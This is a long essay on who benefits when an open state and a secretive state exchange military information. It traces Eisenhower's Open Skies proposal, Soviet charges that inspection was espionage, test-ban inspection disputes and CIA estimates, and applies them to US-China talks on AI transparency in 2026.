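# Who gains from mutual transparency between an open and a secretive state, from Open Skies to AI

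## The question and its background

Under mutual transparency, rival states give each other the same kinds of information or access. States have used it mostly in arms control, where each side wants evidence about the other's forces before it limits its own. The formal obligations are usually identical, but their effects can be very unequal because one state may already be much more open than the other.

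Suppose two states, A and B, have 100 military sites each. A publishes its maps, and B already knows where 90 of A's sites are. B keeps its maps secret, and A has located only 20 of B's. They then sign a treaty requiring each to hand over a full list of its sites. Both have the same duty, but A reveals 10 locations that its rival did not have, while B reveals 80. B's officials could reasonably call that a bad bargain, and A's officials could reasonably answer that they are asking B only for what A also provides.

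Asymmetric openness is the gap between what A and B can learn about each other without an agreement. B is the secretive state, meaning that its press, firms and institutions reveal little that the government wants hidden. Secrecy is a matter of degree and varies by subject, so a state can be open about its budget and closed about its laboratories. Unilateral monitoring is what a state learns about a rival without the rival's cooperation, from public sources, satellites and spying. Added disclosure is whatever an agreement reveals beyond that, in this case 10 sites for A and 80 for B.

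### Eisenhower's proposal of 1955

The best-known real case dates from the mid-1950s. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons and bombers to carry them, and planners on each side feared a surprise attack that would destroy their forces on the ground. Both countries remembered being surprised in 1941, the Americans by Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and the Soviets by the German invasion. Warning of such an attack depended on knowing where the other side kept its aircraft and whether it was massing them. A Soviet attaché in Washington could buy maps and trade magazines, but the Soviet government closed much of its territory to foreigners.

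On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the plan that became known as Open Skies. The United States and the Soviet Union would each give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments", covering the whole country, and let the other's aircraft photograph its territory from the air. The flights would let each side check the other's blueprint instead of trusting it, and with the blueprint, the aircraft would not have to search a continent for unlisted sites. In later terms, the blueprint was a declaration and the flights were verification, or checking whether the other side keeps an agreement. According to the U.S. State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, the flights were to inspect nuclear facilities and launchpads. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused, and Soviet officials called the idea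 espionage.

Inspection had been the sticking point in disarmament talks since 1946. American negotiators wanted inspectors in place before they gave up any weapons, because they saw little value in a promise to disarm that nobody could check. The Soviets wanted weapons banned first and thought that inspection before disarmament would benefit the other side. By 1955 both governments had also accepted that inspectors could no longer be sure of finding hidden nuclear material, so attention moved from counting bombs to watching for preparations to attack. In May of that year the Soviet Union proposed control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields, so the State Department's description of a Soviet policy of rejecting international inspection "in any form" is slightly overstated.

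Despite the refusal, the Central Intelligence Agency flew U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union from July 1956, at about 70,000 feet, until a Soviet missile brought one down on 1 May 1960. Ten days later Eisenhower acknowledged the flights and defended them as necessary in the absence of an open skies agreement. Satellites soon took over the surveillance. Such spying reduces what the secretive state would newly reveal under any later treaty. If A's spy planes find 40 more of B's sites, B's added disclosure falls from 80 to 40, even though B has agreed to nothing.

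### What transparency about AI could mean

A state could show a rival several things about its AI, and some would reveal much more than others. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, released or not.

- A government or company could declare large training runs. It would tell the other side when it was about to train a model with more than an agreed amount of compute, meaning the chips and processing time that go into training and running AI. A rival would learn from this how fast the other side is moving.
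- Each side could report incidents, for example when a model breaks into an outside computer system. An alert can be short and still reveal what the model is able to do.
- The two could share what they learn from testing. In a commentary for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would start with testing protocols and red teaming, which is the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its faults. Methods are safer to share than results. A method shows how a developer looks for a danger, and a result shows whether its model has it.
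- Each could admit inspectors to data centers or laboratories. This is on-site inspection, a visit by the other side's or an international body's inspectors to a facility.

An on-site inspector also learns things beyond the fact being checked, a difficulty that the map case leaves out. Someone who comes to count chips also sees how the operator has cooled, connected and guarded them. This collateral information may be worth more than the fact itself. Access good enough to prove compliance may also expose a state to attack or competition, a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off.

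Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model without an invitation, although its developer may keep the training data and methods secret. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China that researchers anywhere can examine such a model and check it against a standard, with no "blind trust" between governments. But a rival cannot learn from the finished model what its developer is training now.

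### Where the talks stand in December 2026

Eisenhower began by proposing almost complete openness, while American and Chinese officials have begun with only talks and a promise to call each other. According to Fudan University, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and a first round followed in Geneva in May 2024. It went poorly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

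The subject came back because of one AI model, Claude Mythos. In April 2026 its American developer, Anthropic, announced that the model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing the next month, and on 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

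In September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that they did not discuss export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry described that month's exchange on AI as the first within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September both governments announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, with another round due in November.

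The two announcements, printed together in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost phrase for phrase, except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text uses "AI", even though the White House had announced that both sides would use the new term. More importantly, Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

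On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity", and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's account of the speech, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Best practices are methods, and Bessent did not promise to share test results, so each government could take part in any such exchange without telling the other how its best models performed.

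Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Bessent described the agreement more narrowly the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. That is a statement of policy that obliges neither side to show the other anything. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in data centers abroad. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. These details come from a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which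 also reported that the leaders would next meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

People who want the talks to succeed disagree about their purpose. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some limits on China's development of AI and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with defined red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ask too much. They want each side to describe the risks it sees and the remedies it uses, regardless of what the other offers, rather than negotiate. Red lines might come later if trust grows. This approach avoids the quarrel over equal terms because neither side is trading, but it also lets each government share very little, as a secretive one probably will.

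On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue through its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The plan covers human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). In a letter dated the day before, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned that no known method ensures a model "consistently acts as its developers intend", as Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

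Independent checks would go further than anything Washington and Beijing have announced between themselves, because an outsider could detect a false disclosure. They are also the measure most likely to meet resistance. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

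### Three questions that people run together

The claim that an exchange of information favors one side can mean at least three different things. Much of the argument since 1955 has repeated itself because people answered the question in one sense and believed they had settled it in another.

In the map case, A learns more than the other state, by 80 sites to 10. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a claim of this kind about AI from some former American officials, who argue that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They may well be right, but comparing the two sides' gains also requires an estimate of what Beijing learns.

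How much a state loses by being seen depends on what a rival can do with the facts revealed. Some facts are much more useful than others, so counting sites does not show which state loses more. A published the locations of 90 sites because it did not mind who knew them, so the 10 it held back may be the ones that matter most, such as a submarine base or a code-breaking center. The 80 that B hid may be mostly barracks, kept secret out of habit. But if B has only a few bombers and their safety depends on nobody knowing where they are, one accurate list could leave B with no deterrent. In AI, learning that a frontier model failed a safety test is useful to a competitor, but learning how the developer trained the model could save the competitor months.

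Without verification, the secretive state, B, can cheat more easily than the open state, A. If A leaves a base off its list, a local newspaper has probably written about the base, and a legislator may ask why it is missing. B can leave out 15 of its 80 sites that are unknown to A, and A has only its own monitoring to catch the omission.

The answers can differ within a single treaty. After B cheats, A still learns 65 new locations and B still learns 10, so the open state has learned more and the secretive state has cheated. A Soviet official who complained that the open state learned more would not have contradicted an American senator who complained that the secretive state cheated. For AI, it is also not obvious which of the two countries is the open one.

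People have answered these questions in four ways. Soviet negotiators held that inspection was a form of spying, because the open state would learn military secrets and give only publicly available facts in return. Critics in the open states feared that the secretive state would gain more, because it would learn whatever they showed and still hide what it liked. Others think strength matters more than openness, because the stronger state can do more with what it sees. Some hold that both sides can gain, because a state that can see its rival's forces has less reason to assume the worst and arm against it.

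## The Soviet charge that inspection was espionage

From the mid-1950s into the 1960s, Soviet officials called inspection a form of spying. They objected mainly to its timing, because a state that opens its territory before anyone has disarmed gives its rival a list of targets while the rival keeps all its bombers. They said very little about American openness, which matters most to the argument when one side is open and the other secretive.

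### The conversation at Geneva

On 21 July 1955, soon after proposing Open Skies to the Geneva conference, Eisenhower explained it again over a buffet to Khrushchev and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, was present and drafted the American record. His *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955) describes the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev thought the flights would merely confirm the "fragmentary information" that both countries' intelligence services already had. He also thought that the way to lower tension was to reduce armaments, and that the flights would leave them as they were or even let them grow. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defense minister, joined the group and said that as a military man he agreed.

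Confirming fragmentary information matters because an air force cannot plan much around rumors of an airfield near some town. With a photograph, it can assign the airfield to a bomber crew. In the map case, A may suspect that B has a base in some valley without knowing exactly where, and B is worse off once A's camera locates it.

Still, in Bohlen's record of the conversation, Khrushchev spoke of intelligence on both sides and never claimed that the Americans would learn more than the Soviets.

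The record also does not contain the phrase people usually quote from that evening, that Open Skies was a "bald espionage plot", and Bohlen's memorandum does not even include the word "espionage". The arms control researcher Jane Boulden (1990), in *Open Skies*, took the phrase from Eisenhower's 1963 memoir *Mandate for Change*, where Eisenhower was summarizing Khrushchev, not quoting him. Eisenhower also wrote that he kept trying to persuade Khrushchev until the conference closed, so Khrushchev may have used similar words on another occasion. The doubt is only about the quotation, because Soviet officials soon made the same charge in their own words.

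### What Bulganin offered instead

The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had at first been friendlier. According to Eisenhower, Bulganin told the conference that the proposal seemed to have real merit. Two weeks later he told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that aerial photography could not give the expected results, because both countries were so large that "if desired, one can conceal anything".

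The complaint that the flights were useless is consistent with the complaint that they were spying. A photograph can prove that an airfield exists, but it can't prove that nothing is hidden in a forest. Aerial photography could therefore be good at finding targets and poor at showing that a state had hidden nothing, which was the worst possible combination from the Soviet side.

Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower on 19 September 1955. According to Boulden, he had no objection in principle to exchanging information about armed forces, but he wanted all states to submit it to an international control organization. He also complained that the plan covered only the territory of the two countries, and he wanted the cameras to cover American forces and installations on allied land as well. This was a fair point about reciprocity. Suppose that, in the map case, the 30 of A's bases closest to B are in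 a neighboring country. A treaty that opened only home territory would not let B see the bases it had most reason to watch.

Moscow's alternative was the system of ground control posts it had proposed in May. An army preparing to invade has to move through ports, railway junctions and airfields, so inspectors stationed there could give some warning. An inspector at a railway junction sees little else, so the host reveals much less incidental information than it would to an aircraft crossing the whole country.

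In his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* (October 1955), Eisenhower said that the United States could accept the ground teams as well as the flights. In August, American negotiators had submitted a plan to the United Nations that combined ground observers with the flights and the exchange of blueprints. Each side would deliver similar types of information at the same time, and a representative of the host country would ride on every flight. Eisenhower later told Bulganin that he had agreed to ground inspection on the assumption that the Soviets would agree to the flights, but they had not agreed.

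The posts would have become less useful as missiles replaced aircraft. In 1961 Khrushchev was still offering to allow inspectors at junctions, ports and airfields, but not near missiles while the United States kept bases abroad. He also said that missiles were now the main Soviet weapon and that aviation was "retreating into history", so the inspectors would have been watching for a kind of attack he thought obsolete.

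Moscow was willing to discuss aerial photography in some areas. In November 1956 Bulganin offered to consider it in Europe, to a depth of 800 kilometers on either side of the line between the two alliances, where Western forces would be photographed too. The next spring the two sides argued about where such zones should lie. The Soviets proposed one in the Far East and the western United States that would have opened about 7.1 million square kilometers of each country. Boulden explains that equal areas did not settle the matter, because land full of factories and bases was worth more to an inspector than the same area of empty country.

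In August 1957 the Western powers offered to open all of the continental United States and Canada to inspection in return for inspection of all of the Soviet Union, with a smaller Arctic zone as a fallback. In its reply on 27 August, the Soviet Union accused American and NATO military chiefs of wanting "the fullest possible information" on the location of the most important Soviet industrial and communications centers, and said the real purpose was to prepare an aggressive war.

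### Control without disarmament

By 1959 the Soviet government had turned the complaint into a general principle. On 18 September it issued a declaration proposing that all states abolish their armed forces within four years. The government said it favored strict international control over disarmament, but not control bodies that became "organs for the collection of intelligence data" while nobody was disarming. *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986), a Soviet collection of documents, reprints the declaration in full.

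The most interesting passage concerns nuclear material, which the same plants could make for power stations and for bombs. To remove all suspicion that a state was diverting some of it to bombs, foreign inspectors would need access to a very large number of plants, which would amount to "a sort of foreign trusteeship" over much of the economy. The same difficulty arises wherever permitted and forbidden work go on in the same building, because an inspector looking for the forbidden work has to see the permitted work too.

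Khrushchev presented the plan to the General Assembly that day. He said that his government supported "genuine disarmament under control" and opposed "control without disarmament". He argued that while states distrusted one another, none could disclose its military secrets without harming its own security. Once everyone had disarmed, he said, states would have nothing to hide, and the inspectors could "display their zeal to the maximum". The declaration therefore left aerial photography until the very end.

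In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman treat the 1959 proposal as evidence that Soviet leaders understood the trade-off between transparency and security. They quote a passage about information that "might be used to the detriment of national security". The passage comes from an account published in 1990 but is close to what Khrushchev said at the time.

The Americans had a serious objection to this plan, which John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, explained to Khrushchev in July 1961. In the Soviet notes of their talks, Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), McCloy asks Khrushchev to suppose that a state starts with a quantity *a* of some weapon and destroys a quantity *b*, which should leave *a* − *b*. Inspectors who watch only the destruction learn *b*. If they see workmen cut up 100 bombers,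 the state may have none left, or it may have started with 400 and kept 300. To find out, they have to know how many it had at the beginning or count how many it has now.

McCloy added that a hidden weapon matters more as the others disappear, and that a single concealed bomb would be enormously important after everyone else had disarmed. Khrushchev admitted that nobody could find every hidden bomb. He proposed destroying the missiles, aircraft and launch pads instead, since a bomb is little use without a way to deliver it. McCloy replied that a state could hide missiles too.

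Khrushchev gave his fuller answer the next morning, as recorded in *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1961). He said that inspection before disarmament would be "nothing other than intelligence". The Americans would see what the Soviet Union had, he argued, and might then decide not to disarm. He wanted each stage of disarmament to have its own inspection, which would not extend to the next stage.

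The strongest part of the Soviet case is that a state cannot take back what it has revealed, even if it later abandons its promise to disarm. If the agreement collapses after the inspection, the side that revealed more is worse off than if it had never signed. McCloy's equally good objection was that an inspector allowed to see only what a state chooses to destroy cannot tell how dangerous that state still is.

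Two months later the negotiators found a way to agree without settling this. McCloy and Valerian Zorin, the Soviet representative, were drafting a statement of principles for future talks, and Zorin accepted the American text except for one sentence, which called for inspectors to verify the forces that states kept as well as those they gave up. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Dean advised Washington, on balance, to drop the sentence. They reasoned that the Soviets had accepted so much else that refusing to drop it would look like a pretext, and that both governments could reserve their positions.

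Washington agreed, and McCloy restated the American demand in a letter on 20 September. Zorin replied the same day that the Soviet Union would accept control over disarmament but not over armaments, and he described inspection of retained forces as legalized espionage. Zorin and Stevenson (1961) sent the General Assembly the published text, *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*, which promised inspectors "unrestricted access without veto to all places as necessary" for effective verification. It also made the extent of control depend on the measures under way at each stage. American officials could read the promise of access as permission to count the remaining bombers, while Soviet officials could cite the limit on control to refuse.

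### Three inspections or seven

A ban on nuclear tests ought to have been easier. It would restrict weapons from the first day, so nobody could call it control without disarmament, and the Soviets had asked for it themselves. In December 1957 Bulganin proposed that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stop testing on 1 January (*Letter, Nikolai Bulganin to Dwight D. Eisenhower*, 1957).

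Yet Khrushchev told McCloy that inspectors under a test ban would have "even greater opportunities" for espionage than the Open Skies flights or the U-2. Instruments could detect explosions in the air and under water from far away, but the seismographs of the time could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. To find out which had occurred, inspectors would have to visit the site. A treaty might therefore bring foreigners to any part of the country where the ground had shaken, including areas the government had closed.

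Soviet negotiators accepted that some tremors would need more information, but they wanted inspections to be voluntary. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviets thought compulsory visits would pick up information "not relevant to the purpose of verification". The Americans saw little value in voluntary inspections, because a state that was cheating could refuse them.

In 1961 the two sides also began to argue about who would be in charge. Instead of a single neutral administrator, the Soviets wanted a troika, with one administrator each from the Western, socialist and neutral countries. Khrushchev had been angry about the United Nations operation in the Congo, and said he could trust neither Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld nor anyone else who might act as "a master in our country". McCloy considered the troika a step backwards, and told Khrushchev that instruments would determine which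 tremors were suspicious. That November Zorin told a UN committee that only general and complete disarmament could settle the question of tests, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961).

To ease the problem, three Americans and three Soviets outlined a large system of automatic seismic stations at a September 1962 meeting of the Pugwash Conference, an unofficial gathering of scientists. The Federation of American Scientists described the idea that November. Sealed "black boxes" would record tremors without staff, and an international authority would periodically collect them and read the results. The boxes were a good answer to the charge of espionage because they could not be used to look at missile sites. However, they could not be used to examine a suspicious hole in the ground, and the Americans continued to want visits as well.

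By early 1963 Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language.

The superpowers' negotiation stuck on a difference of four visits a year, which mattered more than it appears to. Suppose that 100 doubtful tremors occur in a year, and that five of them are secret tests. If inspectors pick tremors at random, three visits give them about a 14 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven give them about 31 percent. Better seismographs would raise both figures by letting inspectors skip the obvious earthquakes.

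No calculation of this kind could establish which chance was good enough, and Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. Each government was deciding how much doubt to accept, and its opponents at home could always find more reasons for doubt. One of their favorites was decoupling, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. When McCloy suggested that salt mines could be used, Khrushchev, who had been a miner, told him that it was impossible in practice. The effect was real, but how much a cheat could gain from it depended on the rock, the digging and any other traces the work left. American opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favored the cheat.

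The Soviet offer of three inspections also weakens the espionage charge a little. If Moscow had considered every foreign inspector an intolerable spy, it would not have offered any inspections. By then it was willing to give up a little secrecy and was bargaining over how much.

The treaty signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could watch the other with its own instruments. The negotiators left out underground tests, the part of the ban that needed visits by inspectors. McCloy had suggested nearly the same arrangement to Khrushchev in 1961, saying that the two countries might first ban the explosions they could already detect and extend the treaty when they had better instruments. Because each side could monitor the banned tests on its own, they reached a deal without settling who was right about inspectors, and both went on testing underground.

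### The missing argument about openness

In these statements, Soviet officials objected that inspection would reveal targets, come too early, miss the American bases abroad and give foreigners authority on Soviet soil. The statements do not include the claim that inspection was unfair because the United States was already open. A secretive state could raise all of these objections against an equally secretive rival.

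In his talks with McCloy, Khrushchev said that he read the American press closely. When McCloy mentioned a proposed bomb that would kill people and leave property standing, Khrushchev said that the Soviets had read about it in the newspapers. He did not use this as an argument against inspection. McCloy was the one who contrasted the two countries, saying that the United States could not keep a nuclear test secret and did not know whether some large explosions in the Soviet Union were nuclear. Khrushchev denied any difference, saying that it was "also impossible to keep such things a secret among us".

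The Soviet diplomat probably talked about sovereignty and bombing targets because that was easier than arguing that the Americans had already given away their secrets. That argument would have required him to tell the United Nations that his own government hid far more.

A 1951 CIA estimate judged that the United States would gain relatively more collateral information from inspection because the Soviet system was closed. This supports the Soviet position, but it is an American analysis, so the claim that mutual inspection favors the open side combines Soviet objections with American reasoning. The claim is still reasonable, because any danger from photographs of airfields is greatest for the state whose airfields its rival has not yet found.

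### How well the charge stands up

Some American officials privately thought that the Soviet fear was real. Coe and Vaynman cite a top secret 1963 paper, prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in which analysts judged that the main Soviet concern about inspection was military, because access to Soviet territory could reveal more targets and make it easier to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. They considered it secondary that Soviet leaders disliked having any authority on their soil that they did not control.

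The United States wanted photographs of Soviet territory enough to begin U-2 flights less than a year after the Geneva summit. The flights gave Soviet officials strong evidence that aerial inspection and aerial espionage produced the same pictures. But the Soviets achieved little by refusing Open Skies, because the Americans photographed their territory anyway and the Soviets gave up the right to photograph American territory in return.

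Some American offers may also have been insincere. Eisenhower got the idea of aerial inspection from a panel of experts at the Quantico marine base, who wanted to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If it was not, the United States could justify a large program of military spending to keep its lead. Boulden writes that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles came to support the proposal because it had "drama and substance" and carried no risk for the United States. Eisenhower reportedly expected the Soviets to refuse, although in his memoir he described a moment of real hope after Bulganin spoke. Coe and Vaynman report that in later negotiations Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that a Soviet refusal would leave it with the "moral high ground".

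The Soviet government had suspected as much, and said in the 1959 declaration that the states making such far-reaching demands had no wish to accept them. An insincere offer can still be fair, and Moscow could have exposed any insincerity by accepting. But if some of the people making the offers were counting on a refusal, the Americans had less reason to treat each refusal as proof of bad intentions, as they habitually did.

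The espionage charge is least convincing in the case of the Arctic. In August 1957 the Soviets dismissed a proposed Arctic inspection zone, saying that flights over barren country would yield no useful information. The following April they complained to the Security Council that American bombers were flying over the Arctic toward the Soviet Union, and the United States proposed an inspection zone there. It would have covered the land north of the Arctic Circle, along with Alaska and the northeastern tip of Siberia. Ten of the Council's eleven members voted for it on 2 May 1958, but the Soviet Union vetoed it, calling it an attempt to gather espionage information. The second zone was somewhat larger, but it is unlikely that the area had gone from having nothing useful to see to having secrets to protect in eight months, so the espionage charge seems to have been an excuse in this case.

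The Soviet Union sometimes accepted inspection, and even proposed it. In 1959 it accepted on-site inspection under the Antarctic Treaty, where inspectors would find no Soviet missiles. In the mid-1960s, during talks on freezing the number of missiles, it proposed inspections of declared missiles and the factories that made them, presumably because it wanted to catch American cheating. Soviet leaders were weighing what inspection would expose against what they needed to learn from it long before they opened their missile bases in the late 1980s.

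### The American reply

Eisenhower answered that secrecy had caused the fear. At the Geneva buffet he told Zhukov that Zhukov would surely have paid a great many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure each side that the other was not about to attack. In his October letter to Bulganin he hoped that an exchange would "dispel much of the present fear and suspicion" and so make it easier to agree on arms reductions.

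Eisenhower thought that secrecy produced fear and that fear produced weapons, so he wanted to begin by reducing secrecy. In the 1959 declaration, the Soviet government argued that the arms race kept distrust alive and that no state would let foreign inspectors into its military plants while that distrust lasted, so it wanted to begin with the weapons. Both accounts can be true, since each side's weapons give the other a reason to hide and each side's hiding gives the other a reason to arm. That leaves open which side should go first, and the Soviet Union, as the weaker power in 1955, had more reason to worry about disclosing its maps first.

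The remark about rubles also helped Khrushchev's case more than Eisenhower may have intended. A photograph that shows no bombers massing on an airfield is reassuring for a day or two, but it also shows where the airfield is, which will still be useful to an attacker years later. Each side would have to keep flying to stay reassured, while an attacker would need only one good set of pictures to locate targets. The Soviet control posts, for all their faults, came closer to providing warning of an attack without revealing where the targets were.

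## The fear that the secretive side would gain more

Four years before Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, the Central Intelligence Agency considered whether the United States might lose from mutual inspection of armed forces. Its analysts expected the United States to learn more than the Soviet Union at first. They worried about the later stage, when Soviet inspectors would have finished with barracks and airfields and would want to see laboratories.

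### The estimate of 1951

The analysts explained their reasoning in Special Estimate SE-4, a top secret paper since published as the CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*. They assumed that the two countries would count all their forces and weapons, including police and atomic bombs, and let inspectors check the count. The census would proceed in phases, as a first step toward limiting arms.

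They began by saying they were "convinced" that the Soviet Union would both sign and carry out such an agreement in bad faith.

Their second conclusion was that American negotiators could probably arrange the early phases to teach Washington more than Moscow, because the Soviet Union already had "far more information" on the United States than the United States had on it. *The Yale Report*, an article by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent, describes another document of the time, a 627-page study of American combat forces as they stood on 1 September 1951. Kent gave the article the heading "Military secrets in an open society", and the study's length suggests that the United States kept few such secrets from outsiders.

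The analysts thought that after the early phases there was a growing danger that the Soviet Union would get the more valuable information. In the map case, suppose that the 10 sites A kept off its maps are laboratories and weapons plants. A first phase that covers barracks and airfields gives A dozens of new locations and B almost nothing. The last phase opens those 10 sites, and if A's weapons are more advanced, B may learn more from visiting them than A learned from all of B's barracks.

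Atomic research was the clearest example. Coe and Vaynman quote the analysts' judgment that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection there, because Soviet intelligence on the subject was limited. So although the United States was the open state about its number of divisions in 1951, it had a great deal to hide in atomic research.

The analysts therefore recommended four rules:

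- The two sides should release the least sensitive information first.
- They should leave out sensitive research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons altogether. The analysts called these "the measure of US technological superiority".
- Inspectors should be as free as possible to check numbers, types and sizes, but should avoid technical specifications and performance data.
- Each step should happen in both countries at the same time.

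The analysts acknowledged that the third rule would also limit American inspectors to counting, and that the United States would therefore learn less about Soviet weapons. Elsewhere in the estimate, they gave an early statement of the transparency–security trade-off, writing that protecting American secrets and forcing the Soviets to disclose theirs were "largely contradictory" aims.

In the end they doubted their own plan. In theory the early phases would favor the United States, but they thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve, because the Soviets might learn in an early phase what the Americans had reserved for a later one. Even inspectors sent only to count new bombers would learn more about the bombers than their number.

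The plan also gave the Soviet Union very little reason to take part, a weakness the conclusions do not mention. Moscow would give up the most in the early phases and then find that the Americans had excluded the things it most wanted to see. The United States would have the best reason to walk away just as those phases ended. Khrushchev warned McCloy of almost this danger in 1961. A Soviet official who read the analysts' advice on phasing would have concluded that they were acting in bad faith, much as they were sure the Soviets would.

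The CIA reviewed the estimate in 1954, comparing the two sides' likely advantages in fields such as nuclear and conventional military research. In the sentence Coe and Vaynman quote from the review, the agency warned of a "grave danger" that the Soviets would succeed in exploiting a census, repeating the 1951 text almost word for word. The agency had evidently not changed its mind, but the repeated sentence adds little independent support for the original estimate.

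### American secrets in later negotiations

For most of the Cold War, American officials rarely had to act on this fear, because they expected the Soviets to refuse inspection. When they considered what Soviet inspectors might see, they often became cautious.

In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. American officials noted privately that inspectors checking a ban on re-entry vehicles, the parts of missiles that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might learn sensitive details of American warheads. They decided that opening the relevant plants to inspectors was not in the American interest, but also that they could not judge Soviet compliance without such access, which ruled out a deal.

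Twenty years later the government was preparing a draft treaty on chemical weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted "unimpeded" access to all military and government-owned facilities. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that the Soviets could then enter sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons simply by filing a complaint. They also thought the United States should not propose terms it could not accept. In 1987, during talks on intermediate-range missiles, Washington dropped its demand for inspections at any time and place, for much the same reason.

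The most striking case is the ban on biological weapons. By the early 1990s, American officials knew that the Soviet Union had broken the ban with an enormous secret program, and they were not sure that Russia had ended it. Routine inspections would have let them check. In a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas concluded that the United States passed up this chance primarily to protect its own biodefense program. If so, the open state chose to protect its own secrets over inspecting a state it knew had cheated.

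These decisions are good evidence that the fear was sincere, since it led officials to give up information about Soviet weapons. It is harder to know whether Soviet inspectors would have learned as much as the officials feared.

### What a leader's methods are worth

The same argument applies to AI, with training methods in place of bombers. Suppose an American laboratory is eight months ahead of a Chinese one, and much of its lead comes from unpublished training methods. Under an agreement, each side visits the other, and the Chinese visitors learn of a method that their laboratory would have needed three months to find, which cuts the lead to five months. The American visitors learn something too, but it may well be a method their laboratory tried and replaced last year.

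A training method is also easier to use than a bomber design. A state that learns the design still needs the right alloys, tools and factories to build the bomber. A researcher who learns which of 50 possible training methods works can try it the following week on computers the laboratory already has.

The follower can't use all of the leader's methods, because some need more compute than it has. According to an estimate in ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), China has one-seventh of America's computing power. This shortage gives Chinese laboratories a strong reason to find ways of training with less compute, which an American laboratory might be glad to learn. The leader's secrets are probably still worth more on average, but the follower's have value too.

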